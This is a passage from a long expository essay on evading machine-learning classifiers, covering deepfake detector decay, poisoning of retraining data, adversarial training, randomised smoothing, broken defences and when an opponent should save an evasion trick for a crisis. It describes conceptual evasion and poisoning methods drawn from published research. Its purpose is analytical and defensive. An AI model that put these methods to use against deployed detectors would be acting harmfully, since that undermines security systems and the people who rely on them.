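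The low scores have other causes besides age. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether the items were real, so the collection is harder to classify than what most users see. It also includes many languages, and videos in which only some of the faces are fake. Poor tuning lowered the scores too. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of one of the simple image detectors that had done badly, and it reached 81%, close to the best commercial product.

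*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of time more cleanly. It uses two editions of a collection of videos of people talking to a webcam, with fakes made by different programs about six months apart. A detector trained on the older edition caught 98.7% of the fakes in that edition but only 64.2% of those in the newer one. A detector trained on the newer edition caught 99.2% of the newer fakes. The two editions also show different people, but this probably explains little of the drop, because each detector did well on unfamiliar faces from its own edition.

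The newest detectors still have this problem. *DF26* (2026) tested two video detectors that had scored 94.3 and 92.3 out of 100 on an older collection, again measured by the area under the curve. On videos from generators they had not been trained on, the first scored 49.8, which is no better than guessing, and the second scored 63.1.

People who build video generators mostly want convincing videos and may not care about detectors. These figures therefore show how much a detector's performance can drop even when few of the changes to generators are aimed at it. An opponent who tests his fakes against the detector could presumably reduce its performance further, but that takes extra work.

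### What limits the opponent

An opponent can't use every change that would fool a classifier, because whatever he disguises still has to do its job. Malware has to run, and a military truck has to carry its load. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the spammer could change at most 20 words because his messages had to sell something. When he could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter still caught 73 of his 481 messages.

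Opponents also prefer methods that take little effort. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real attack that used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades. The paper comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

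This is good evidence that simple tricks still work against modern detectors, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labeled it harmless, and the page would not have been among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

A 2021 competition challenged teams to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which would make the winner's method look easier even if it took the team far more time.

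*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that realistic changes to phishing pages that require few resources worsened detectors' performance by only 3 to 10%, and that some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks.

An opponent also needs to know whether a trick worked. Malware writers can often find out. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. Opponents can learn much less from Facebook's spam system. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, it has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and it doesn't return a verdict immediately. Similarly, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders can't normally submit queries to systems that watch a network for intruders.

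An army that watches what happens to its trucks gets unreliable evidence about whether a disguise works. Suppose a new paint scheme halves the risk that a drone hits a truck on a trip, from 20% to 10%. If the army sends out 20 painted trucks and 20 plain ones, it will lose at least as many painted trucks as plain ones about a quarter of the time, by chance. It might then abandon a method that works. It could also keep a useless one after a lucky week, as may have happened with some of the striped trucks in Ukraine.

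### Retraining on the opponent's data

Retraining gives the opponent another opportunity, because he can influence what goes into the new training data. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the original training data. That assumption is more plausible for data collected before the opponent knew about the classifier than for data that developers refresh every month from the front.

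The opponent can manipulate the training data without breaking into a computer or falsifying a label. In the earlier truck example, green paint was such strong evidence that a green truck counted as military even if its shape looked civilian. Suppose the army arranges for another 450 green civilian lorries to drive where the drones are collecting pictures. Green paint now appears on 500 of 1,450 civilian lorries instead of 50 of 1,000, so it is only about 2.8 times as common on military trucks, down from 19 times. After retraining, the combined ratio for a green truck with a civilian shape is 2.8/9, or about 0.3, so the army can hide its green trucks by disguising their shape alone. Checking the labels would not expose the manipulation, because every label in the new data is correct.

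The developers can also make things worse by taking labels from a classifier. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) mentions MORPH, a method that adapts a malware detector using pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own answers treated as correct. This saves a lot of labelling. But if a disguised program gets through, it can enter the next training set as an example of harmless software, making the retrained detector more likely to pass similar programs.

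Labels from other companies' scanners carry a similar risk. Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if none of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, had flagged it. This rule is sensible for a study of past data, since the scanners have had time to start detecting malware they initially missed. But a developer who applied it to last week's apps could label as harmless the very malware that attackers had revised until no scanner flagged it.

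Waiting for better labels reduces this risk but lengthens the delay. If the developers in the 30-day example spend an extra week checking their new pictures, retraining takes 21 days instead of 14, and the average hit rate falls from 62% to 48%.

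## Can a classifier be hardened against evasion?

Retraining helps only against disguises the opponent has already used. Developers can also try to harden a classifier in advance, so that a range of changes to an input won't alter its answer. The method with the best record is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own classifier while they train it.

### Attacks during training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another. The developers look for

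the weights *θ* that minimise the average over (*x*, *y*) of [the largest *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) for any allowed *δ*].

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from before, where *x* is a picture, *y* its true class, *δ* a change within the limit and *L* the loss. Training is otherwise ordinary, but the developers minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause instead of the loss on the unaltered picture. In practice, a program attacks each training picture with projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, which keeps its correct label, and repeats the attack against the new weights.

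The linear truck classifier from earlier shows how adversarial training differs from ordinary training. A picture of a truck scored 1.5, and an attacker who changed each of its 10,000 pixels by 0.01 lowered the score to −0.5, which raised the loss from 0.20 to 0.97. Suppose that the 1,000 pixels covering the gun mount contribute 1.0 to the original score, and the other 9,000 contribute 0.5. If training sets the weights of those 9,000 pixels to zero, the unaltered truck scores only 1.0, with a loss of 0.31. But the attacker can then lower the score by only 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2, so the altered truck scores 0.8, with a loss of 0.37, and the classifier still labels it military. Ordinary training would keep the original weights because they give the lower loss on the unaltered picture (0.20 rather than 0.31), while adversarial training would choose the new ones because they give the lower loss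 on the altered picture (0.37 rather than 0.97).

But the 9,000 pixels did help classify unaltered pictures. If a truck half hidden by a tree scored 0.3 only because of them, the new classifier would miss it.

Adversarial training works only if the attacks used in training are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues tested their attack by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. It reached nearly the same loss every time, so they concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits got more than 89% right, and their network for CIFAR-10 got 46%.

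The second figure has held up well. RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) publicly ranks image classifiers, which its organisers test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In a late 2020 edition, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 44.04% accuracy under attack, while a network with ordinary training fell from 94.78% to 0.00%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly reports that nearly all networks without adversarial training score below 10% under AutoAttack.

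### The price of resistance

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most resistant classifier for each of three image datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes instead of ten.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel, in grey levels | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered pictures |
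|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The top CIFAR-10 score in late 2020 was 65.9%, so scores have improved, but slowly. The newest classifier in Bunzel's data dates from 2024.

The last column overstates how much hardening reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have a different design from the hardened ones. For ImageNet, Bunzel compared all 30 hardened networks with ordinary networks of the same design, and the hardened ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points, but more than half of those comparisons used a similar design instead of an identical one. Bunzel took the ordinary scores from earlier publications and didn't retest the networks, so small differences may not mean much.

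A few percentage points of error can matter a lot when targets are rare. Suppose hardening lowers the road detector's hit rate from 95% to 90% and raises its false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. It then flags 90 military and 396 civilian vehicles, so only 19% of its flags are correct, down from 32%. The analyst has to check 486 vehicles instead of 293, even on days when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

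Hardening also takes more computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that attacking every training picture in ten steps, the usual practice on CIFAR-10, makes each round of training take nine times as much computing. Hardened networks also benefit from being larger and training on more pictures, which adds to the total. Raff, Benaroch and Farris say in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that hardening can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. A developer who has to retrain every two weeks because the enemy keeps repainting its trucks would need that much computing each time.

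### Would scale close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted the results to the formula

loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*.

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training pictures. The other letters are estimated constants, though *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are. More weights and pictures shrink the first two terms, but *E* remains however large the network gets.

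They used these results to plan a larger network, trained on 300 million artificial pictures, which got 74% right under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on CIFAR-10, but Bunzel puts a later network slightly ahead.

According to the formula, accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10^21. Bartoldson and colleagues are extending the trend about a billionfold beyond their data, so the 3,000 years is only a rough indication. A better training method could also change the formula. But the estimate is a good reason to doubt that developers can solve the problem just by scaling up present methods.

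In a small test, people correctly labelled only about 90% of pictures altered to fool the record network, because about a tenth of the time the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the gap between 75% and 100% therefore comes from flaws in the test rather than in the networks.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 networks against visible changes to pictures, such as overlaid coloured geometric patterns. The networks included CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained on captioned pictures. The fitted trend implies that increasing the training data from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures lowers the share of successful attacks only from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in data lowered that share by 3.2 percentage points on average, and a tenfold increase in network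 size lowered it by 13.4. The larger networks also tended to have more data, so these effects are hard to separate. SigLIP had about 155 times as much training data as DINOv2, a network trained on more carefully selected pictures, but did no better.

The researchers also trained three networks on pictures covered with such patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Training a truck detector on a few paint schemes may therefore not harden it, since the army can choose another colour. Six volunteers who classified pictures from ten classes got more than 93% right however dense the pattern was.

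None of these attacks used gradients, so the experiment can't show how well CLIP or SigLIP would resist an attacker who had a copy of the weights. The weights of large image-and-text models are often freely available. Researchers have raised similar doubts about whether anyone can afford to harden large language models.

### A guarantee from noise

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a proof that no attack will succeed, though only for a limited set of changes. The program makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each, drawn independently from a bell curve for every colour value. It then classifies all the copies and reports the majority answer.

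A small change to the picture can't alter the vote much, because the noisy copies of the altered picture look much like those of the original. To get a guarantee, one has to find the worst case. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies count as military. Neyman and Pearson's result, which earlier gave the best threshold for a detector, also shows which classifier would lose this majority fastest as the attacker moves the picture in some direction. It is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to that direction. Since 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of noise away from the original picture. The military share falls to 50% only when the attacker has moved the picture all the way to the boundary. The answer therefore can't change within

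radius = *σ* × *Φ*⁻¹(*p*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the majority's share, and *Φ*⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5 and a majority of 90% give a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who changes them all equally stays within the radius only if each change is at most 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is 0.42 of a grey level on the usual scale of 255. The changes that typically fooled the unprotected AlexNet in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments were about four times as large.

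Repainting an object can change its image far more than this limit allows. Suppose a truck covers 50 by 50 pixels, and new paint changes each of its 7,500 colour values by 0.3. The total change is 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26, which is 40 times the radius. The classifier might still recognise the truck, but the guarantee doesn't cover a change this large.

More noise doesn't necessarily help. Doubling the noise to 1.0 would double the radius if the majority stayed at 90%, but noisier pictures are harder to classify. If the majority fell to 70%, the radius would shrink to 0.52. The program also has to estimate the majority from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that the true majority is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23 at the original noise level. With 10,000 copies, the radius would be 1.60. A drone classifying video in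 flight may not have time to process even 1,000 copies of each frame.

The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a plywood decoy as military, the program certifies that wrong answer with the same radius of 0.64.

### Defences that hid the slope

Researchers have proposed many less computationally demanding defences, and most have failed. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that proved weaker than reported when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, partly with Anish Athalye, examined them in three papers. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), the best known of these papers, from 2018, showed that most of the proposed defences relied on obfuscated gradients without their inventors realising it. These defences stopped attackers from calculating useful slopes but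 did not remove the errors the attackers were looking for.

For example, suppose the developers of the truck classifier make it report only "military" or "civilian" instead of a score. A tiny change to one pixel now almost never changes the output, so every slope is zero and a gradient attack can't work out which changes to make. The classifier seems immune in a test, but the 10,000 small changes that moved the score from 1.5 to −0.5 still turn "military" into "civilian". An attacker who knows about the defence can calculate the slopes from the hidden score, or build the attack on a substitute classifier. If the defence relies on random changes to the picture, the attacker can average the slopes over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did over many views of their turtle.

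In the late-2020 edition of RobustBench, four published defences classified 89% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 0% to 1.35% under attack. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences. According to the project's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, defences with random components often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they have a provable guarantee, as randomised smoothing does (Cohen and colleagues, 2019).

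### How to test a defence

Inventors of a defence can easily overestimate it because they have to test it by attacking it themselves, and a weak attack makes the defence look strong. For most networks, finding the worst possible change to an input exactly is too hard, so any such test gives only an upper limit on accuracy under attack.

A sound evaluation now needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. It should also include a strong standard attack so that results can be compared. *RobustBench* reports that one standard attack, AutoAttack, lowered accuracy below what the original papers had claimed for almost every defence in a large study. The benchmark's organisers still invite adaptive attacks and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. They cite a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues as an example of adaptive evaluation, but say that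 such tests take a lot of time and can't be standardised.

A robustness result is suspect if the classifier does better against attackers who have its weights than against attackers who don't, such as 60% right versus 40%. Attackers with the weights could ignore them and use the other attack, so the attack that used the weights must have got stuck. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated check that recognised hidden gradients in 11 of 12 known cases. This is promising, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 64%.

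Testers need to check the attacks too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which runs different attacks on the same networks under strict limits and measures how close each comes to the best result any of them achieved. It also records the most damaging change each attack found during its run. Many attack programs return only the last change they tried, which may be less damaging.

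Eykholt and colleagues think the field has become too strict with defences and too lenient with attacks. They criticise a published attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumed that a nurse or doctor had the detector's weights and, in its harder version, knew 30% of a week's access records, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 in a week. An attacker who had the other records would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the detector altogether.

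This is a fair criticism of claims about real attacks, but it doesn't excuse a defence that fails an adaptive test. Such a defence may still be useful if the attacker never learns about it, or keeps using one method that the developers can collect examples of. Its developers should claim only that it works under those conditions.

### Is hardening worth the cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not harden their classifiers, because hardening lowers accuracy on every input and helps only with attacks. In their simple model, every attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds, while a hardened one is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes are equally harmful, hardening breaks even when the accuracy it loses equals the original accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If a classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening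 can lower its accuracy by at most 0.95 points, to 94.05%, before counting the cost of training.

The model is generous to hardening. Bunzel's averages for ImageNet are a loss of 8.5 points on unaltered pictures and an accuracy of 46.7% under attack. If an ordinary network gets nothing right under attack, the break-even share of attacks *p* satisfies

*p* × 46.7 = (1 − *p*) × 8.5,

which gives *p* ≈ 15%. Few businesses face attacks on 15% of their inputs. But the result depends heavily on what the mistakes cost. If missing an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls to 1.8%, and if it costs a hundred times as much, to 0.18%. Raff and colleagues accept that these costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank may recover money from an honest borrower it shouldn't have approved, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad.

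Raff and colleagues also recommend simpler safeguards. A company can require customers to register with a credit card before using a classifier, or replace the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of inputs carefully to estimate how common attacks are. If it checks 300 and finds no attacks, they probably make up less than 1% of inputs. In one of the paper's cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and sign with a cryptographic key. This seems much better than trying to build a face classifier that nobody can fool.

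Raff and colleagues' argument is strongest for a service that controls who can submit inputs and can reverse its mistakes. It is weaker for security products that run on customers' computers. In another of their cases, researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance, found the text it associated with harmless files, and added that text to malware. Raff and colleagues say that hardening was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could obtain the program and study it.

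A captured drone gives an army the same opportunity. Raff and colleagues exempt governments, their suppliers and banks from their advice because a hostile state has the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. The simple safeguards also work less well in war. An army can't make enemy trucks register before they drive past a camera, and checking a random sample of vehicles up close may get people killed. Missing one missile launcher can do far more harm than a hundred false alarms. By the break-even calculation, hardening should be worthwhile even if only a few trucks are disguised.

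But that calculation holds only if hardening works against the disguises the enemy uses. RobustBench scores measure resistance to changes of a few grey levels, while paint, nets and branches change the picture far more. Gilmer and colleagues similarly saw no obvious benefit in a road-sign classifier that resists invisible changes but recognises fewer ordinary stop signs. An army would probably do better to train against simulated paint and netting, though Zimmerli and colleagues' networks failed on colours missing from their training data.

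Armies can also use a safeguard outside the classifier, even if the credit card example doesn't apply to them. For instance, a commander could have an analyst look at every column of ten or more heavy vehicles, whatever the detector reports. The enemy couldn't get around that rule with paint. They could split their columns into smaller groups, but their supplies would then probably arrive more slowly.

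## Why might evasion be saved for a crisis?

An opponent who knows how to fool a classifier may have reason to wait. Each time the opponent uses the trick, the other side has a chance to notice it, collect examples and retrain the classifier. If the trick will probably work only once or twice, it may be best to save it for when the stakes are high, such as the first days of a war. The classifier could therefore perform well for years in peacetime, then fail when its users need it most.

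### Double agents and cracked codes

The argument comes from the study of military surprise. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) pointed out that a government can usually surprise an opponent only by risking the resource that makes the surprise possible, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon.

In the Second World War, British intelligence controlled German spies in Britain. These double agents had to send mostly accurate reports to keep the Germans' trust, and one big lie could destroy that trust. The British therefore had good reason to save such a lie for an important occasion. In 1944 they used double agents to help mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in France.

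Cracked codes are similar, because an enemy whose plans keep failing may suspect that someone is reading his messages. According to a popular story, the British government knew from decoded messages that German bombers would attack Coventry in November 1940 and left the city undefended to protect its source. Axelrod notes that Anthony Cave Brown told this as fact, while Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed it.

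Axelrod illustrates the timing problem with a die. The player pays for every roll, and the number that comes up determines his prize if he stops there. The reported averages match a charge of $3.50 per roll and a prize of $3 for each spot. A player who always stops at the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more raises this to $8.25. Waiting for a six is worse than not waiting at all. It takes six rolls on average, which cost $21, and the prize is only $18, so the player loses $3.

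### Stealth and persistence

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted this reasoning to computer attacks. In its model, an attacker knows a weakness in a target's system and can use it now or later. The same model fits someone who knows how to evade a classifier.

The stealth *S* of a method is the probability that it will still work in the next period if its holder uses it now. Its persistence *P* is the probability that it will still work then if he doesn't. A gain in the next period counts only *w* times as much as the same gain now. The holder knows the current stakes *s* and how often stakes are low or high, but not when the stakes will next be high.

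If *V* is the value of having a working method, using it now is worth *s* + *w* × *S* × *V*, and waiting is worth *w* × *P* × *V*. He should therefore use it when

*s* ≥ *w* × (*P* − *S*) × *V*.

The right-hand side is the expected cost of exposing the method. *V* itself depends on how choosy he is. If he acts only when the stakes reach some threshold, which happens in a share *q* of periods and gains him *G* on average, then

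*V* = *q* × *G* / [1 − *w* × *P* + *q* × *w* × (*P* − *S*)].

A hypothetical army has a paint pattern that hides its trucks from an enemy's detector. Hiding them is worth 100 in the 10% of periods that are crises and 1 in the rest. Let *w* be 0.95, *P* 0.9 and *S* 0.2. If the army waits for crises, *q* is 0.1 and *G* is 100, so the pattern is worth 10/0.2115, or about 47. If the army always uses it, *q* is 1 and *G* is 10.9, so the pattern is worth 10.9/0.81, or about 13. The stakes must reach 0.95 × 0.7 × 47, or about 31, to justify using the pattern.

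An opponent has reason to save an evasion method for a crisis because using it is likely to expose it, leaving it unused is not, and rare crises matter far more than ordinary periods. Axelrod and Iliev identify these as the conditions that favour waiting. When the stakes are the same in every period, the opponent should use the method at once and for as long as it works.

### What retraining does to the incentive

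Developers can lower *P* by retraining often, since a new version of the detector may not have the old weakness. The table shows what happens in the example if *P* falls while *S* stays at 0.2.

| Chance that an unused pattern survives a period | Value if saved for crises | Value if used constantly | Stakes that justify use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.3 | 13.5 | 31.4 |
| 70% | 26.1 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
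| 50% | 18.1 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 13.5 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 12.3 | 13.5 | 0 |

If *P* is 20%, the pattern is just as likely to survive whether or not the army uses it, so the army has no reason to hold back. It would then use the pattern in ordinary periods, when a miss does little harm and the developers can learn from it. But this happens only when *P* falls below about 28%. Even if retraining breaks half of all unused patterns in each period, the army is still better off waiting.

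The result also depends on *S* staying the same. Retraining may break patterns that the army has already used as well as those it hasn't. If *S* falls in proportion to *P*, then at a *P* of 20% the pattern is worth 12.1 if the army waits and 11.4 if it doesn't, so the army should still wait. Frequent retraining reliably makes a saved pattern less valuable, but is less certain to make the army use it early.

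Developers should keep secret when they will replace a detector. If an army has a pattern that fools the enemy's detector and knows the detector will be replaced on Friday, it has little to lose by using the pattern on Thursday. If it doesn't know the date, it can't time the pattern's use this way, and it also can't be sure the pattern will still work when a crisis comes.

Axelrod and Iliev make a related prediction about the trade in zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws its maker doesn't yet know about. As more people search for flaws, each flaw is more likely to become known before its holder uses it. Axelrod and Iliev therefore expect holders to use their exploits sooner and for lower stakes.

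Making the stakes more even can also weaken the incentive. Axelrod suggests dividing a treaty on troop withdrawals into stages of similar importance, so that no stage offers an unusually large reward for cheating. Users of a classifier could likewise avoid letting one decisive choice depend on its answer, although crises tend to create such choices.

### What a clean peacetime record is worth

In every calm period, the patient army in the example behaves exactly like an army that has no pattern, so the detector's users can't use twenty calm periods without a hidden truck to tell the two apart. Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about computer security, warning that what people see when stakes are low or moderate is a poor guide to how vulnerable they are.

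The record is more informative about opponents whose stakes hardly change over time. Someone with stolen credit card details gains about as much from using them one week as the next, so has no reason to wait. If a bank would notice such fraud but sees none, the thieves probably don't have a method that works.

Axelrod thought that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also thought that better observation technology may increase the scope for deception. One possible reason is that people who watch an army every day come to rely on its usual behaviour, and a detector that has been right thousands of times could strengthen that habit.

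### Four attempts to fit the model

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases. The first is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It avoided detection for 17 months, so its stealth was good. Axelrod and Iliev think its persistence was low because it depended on four zero-day exploits, any of which might have stopped working. Given good stealth and low persistence, the model recommends early use, which is what happened.

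Their own benchmark casts some doubt on this. They report that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers. At 5% each, the chance that nobody would rediscover any of four flaws in three years is 0.95^4, or about 81%. Persistence could still have been low because the plant might have changed its software or equipment, but the number of exploits alone doesn't establish low persistence.

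The second case is Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which reached 30,000 workstations. The attack had little stealth, since the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute Iran's haste to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

The other two holders did not wait for high stakes. The Chinese army spied on foreign companies for years, although other countries often noticed. The paper suggests that China may have expected its methods to stop working soon, or expected that poorly defended targets would not detect them. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, materials that electronics manufacturers need, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude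 that China should have saved the export cutoff for a more important dispute. That judgement now looks too confident, because China could still use its control of rare earths as leverage against the United States in 2025.

These cases show how to apply the model but hardly test it. Nobody measured stealth or persistence before the attacks, and an analyst who chooses both values afterwards can make the model fit almost any timing. Early use can result from low persistence, high stealth, high stakes or a mistake. The model describes well what a careful opponent would consider, but it is weaker evidence of what real opponents do.

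### War reserve modes

Armed forces deliberately keep some features and operating procedures of their sensors, communications, weapons and other systems for war or an emergency, and seldom or never use them earlier. American military doctrine calls these wartime reserve modes. They help in a war if the enemy doesn't know or understand them beforehand, but he could exploit or neutralise them if he did. In the model's terms, they have high persistence and low stealth.

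Radar is the simplest example. A receiver on an enemy aircraft can measure the frequency, length and spacing of a radar's pulses and compare them with a library of known radars. If the radar's crew switches to a combination the enemy has never recorded, the receiver finds no match.

A learned classifier would have the same problem, and more peacetime training data wouldn't solve it because developers can't record a signal that nobody has transmitted. They could simulate modes that the radar's hardware seems capable of producing, but they would have to guess which ones the enemy has chosen.

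Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) gives a rare public account of a suspected case. American F-35 fighters arrived in Germany in February 2022, eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine, and spent the next months collecting signals from air defences in the region. Colonel Craig Andrle, their wing commander, described looking at an S-300, a Russian-made surface-to-air missile system. He knew what it was, and intelligence reports placed it there, but the aircraft didn't identify it. He said the system was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before".

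The F-35 flagged the object, and technicians updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft. NATO aircraft could then recognise and locate the system. If this was a reserve mode, using it once was enough to make it ineffective, at least against NATO, which is why forces keep such modes hidden.

Andrle was not certain of the cause, as the word "potentially" shows. Defense News doesn't say that the aircraft used machine learning to identify the radar, so this is evidence about withheld signals rather than about learned classifiers. The failure was also fairly safe, because the aircraft flagged something it couldn't identify and another source supplied the answer. A classifier that has to pick one of its known classes might have misidentified the radar, perhaps with high confidence.

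Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) reports that developers are building machine learning into electronic warfare systems to detect threats and adapt countermeasures quickly. Faster adaptation would make a reserve mode less valuable after its first appearance, but it wouldn't necessarily help the defender the first time the mode appears.

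### Crises change honest behaviour too

A classifier can fail in a crisis even if nobody is trying to fool it. Reservists report for duty in their own cars, armies hire civilian lorries, and families leave cities with mattresses on their car roofs. Ships put to sea early, and radio traffic may rise sharply or stop. A detector trained in peacetime has seen few examples of any of this. The crisis causes a distribution shift and leaves little time to collect and label new data.

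On the illustrative road, the detector normally flags 293 vehicles. Suppose people flee a city in overloaded lorries covered with tarpaulins, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 8%. The detector then flags 792 civilian vehicles and the usual 95 military ones. The total triples to 887, although the number of army trucks on the road hasn't changed.

An analyst who still believes in the 2% would wrongly report a large mobilisation, because at the old rates 887 flags would mean about 739 military vehicles on the road. The other side might respond by moving real troops, which the analyst would take as confirmation. The danger is greatest when the alarm concerns a nuclear attack.

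Deliberate evasion is harder to recognise in a crisis. If the detector starts making unusual mistakes, the cause may be a trick the enemy has saved, or it may be refugee movements or the weather. A defender who has never seen the detector operate in a crisis doesn't know what error rate would be normal.

### A thousand copies of one detector

A single trick can defeat every copy of a classifier at once, which makes the trick more valuable to save for a crisis. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each of which fails to recognise a truck 5% of the time. If the drones err independently, about 50 will fail on any given day, and nearly always between 30 and 70. Suppose instead that all 1,000 share a weakness that the enemy exploits on 5% of days. The average is still 50 failures a day, but all the drones fail together on those days and none fail on the rest.

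A commander can plan for 50 failures by sending a few more drones, but that won't help on the day when every drone has the same blind spot. Checking one drone's answer against another's won't help either. If three drones each miss 5% of trucks, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same truck is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. If they run the same software and the truck carries a pattern designed against it, the second and third drones add very little. Viewing the truck from another angle might help, unless the pattern's designers allowed for that.

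Shared software also spreads fixes quickly. Once the F-35's data included the new signal, other NATO aircraft benefited too. An opponent who tries a trick on one drone may find it no longer works on any of them, so he has reason to use it everywhere at once and do as much as he can before the update arrives. An army with a working paint pattern would gain more by painting every truck and moving them all in the days the enemy needs to retrain than by hiding one convoy in peacetime.

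Running several differently trained detectors would limit the damage if a trick that fooled one failed against the others. But attacks built against one detector sometimes work against another, so it is hard to predict how much protection this would give.

### Reasons not to wait

A saved trick may not work, since many attacks that succeed in the laboratory fail against real products. The formula for *V* omits this risk, and a general who relies on an untested pattern could lose a convoy.

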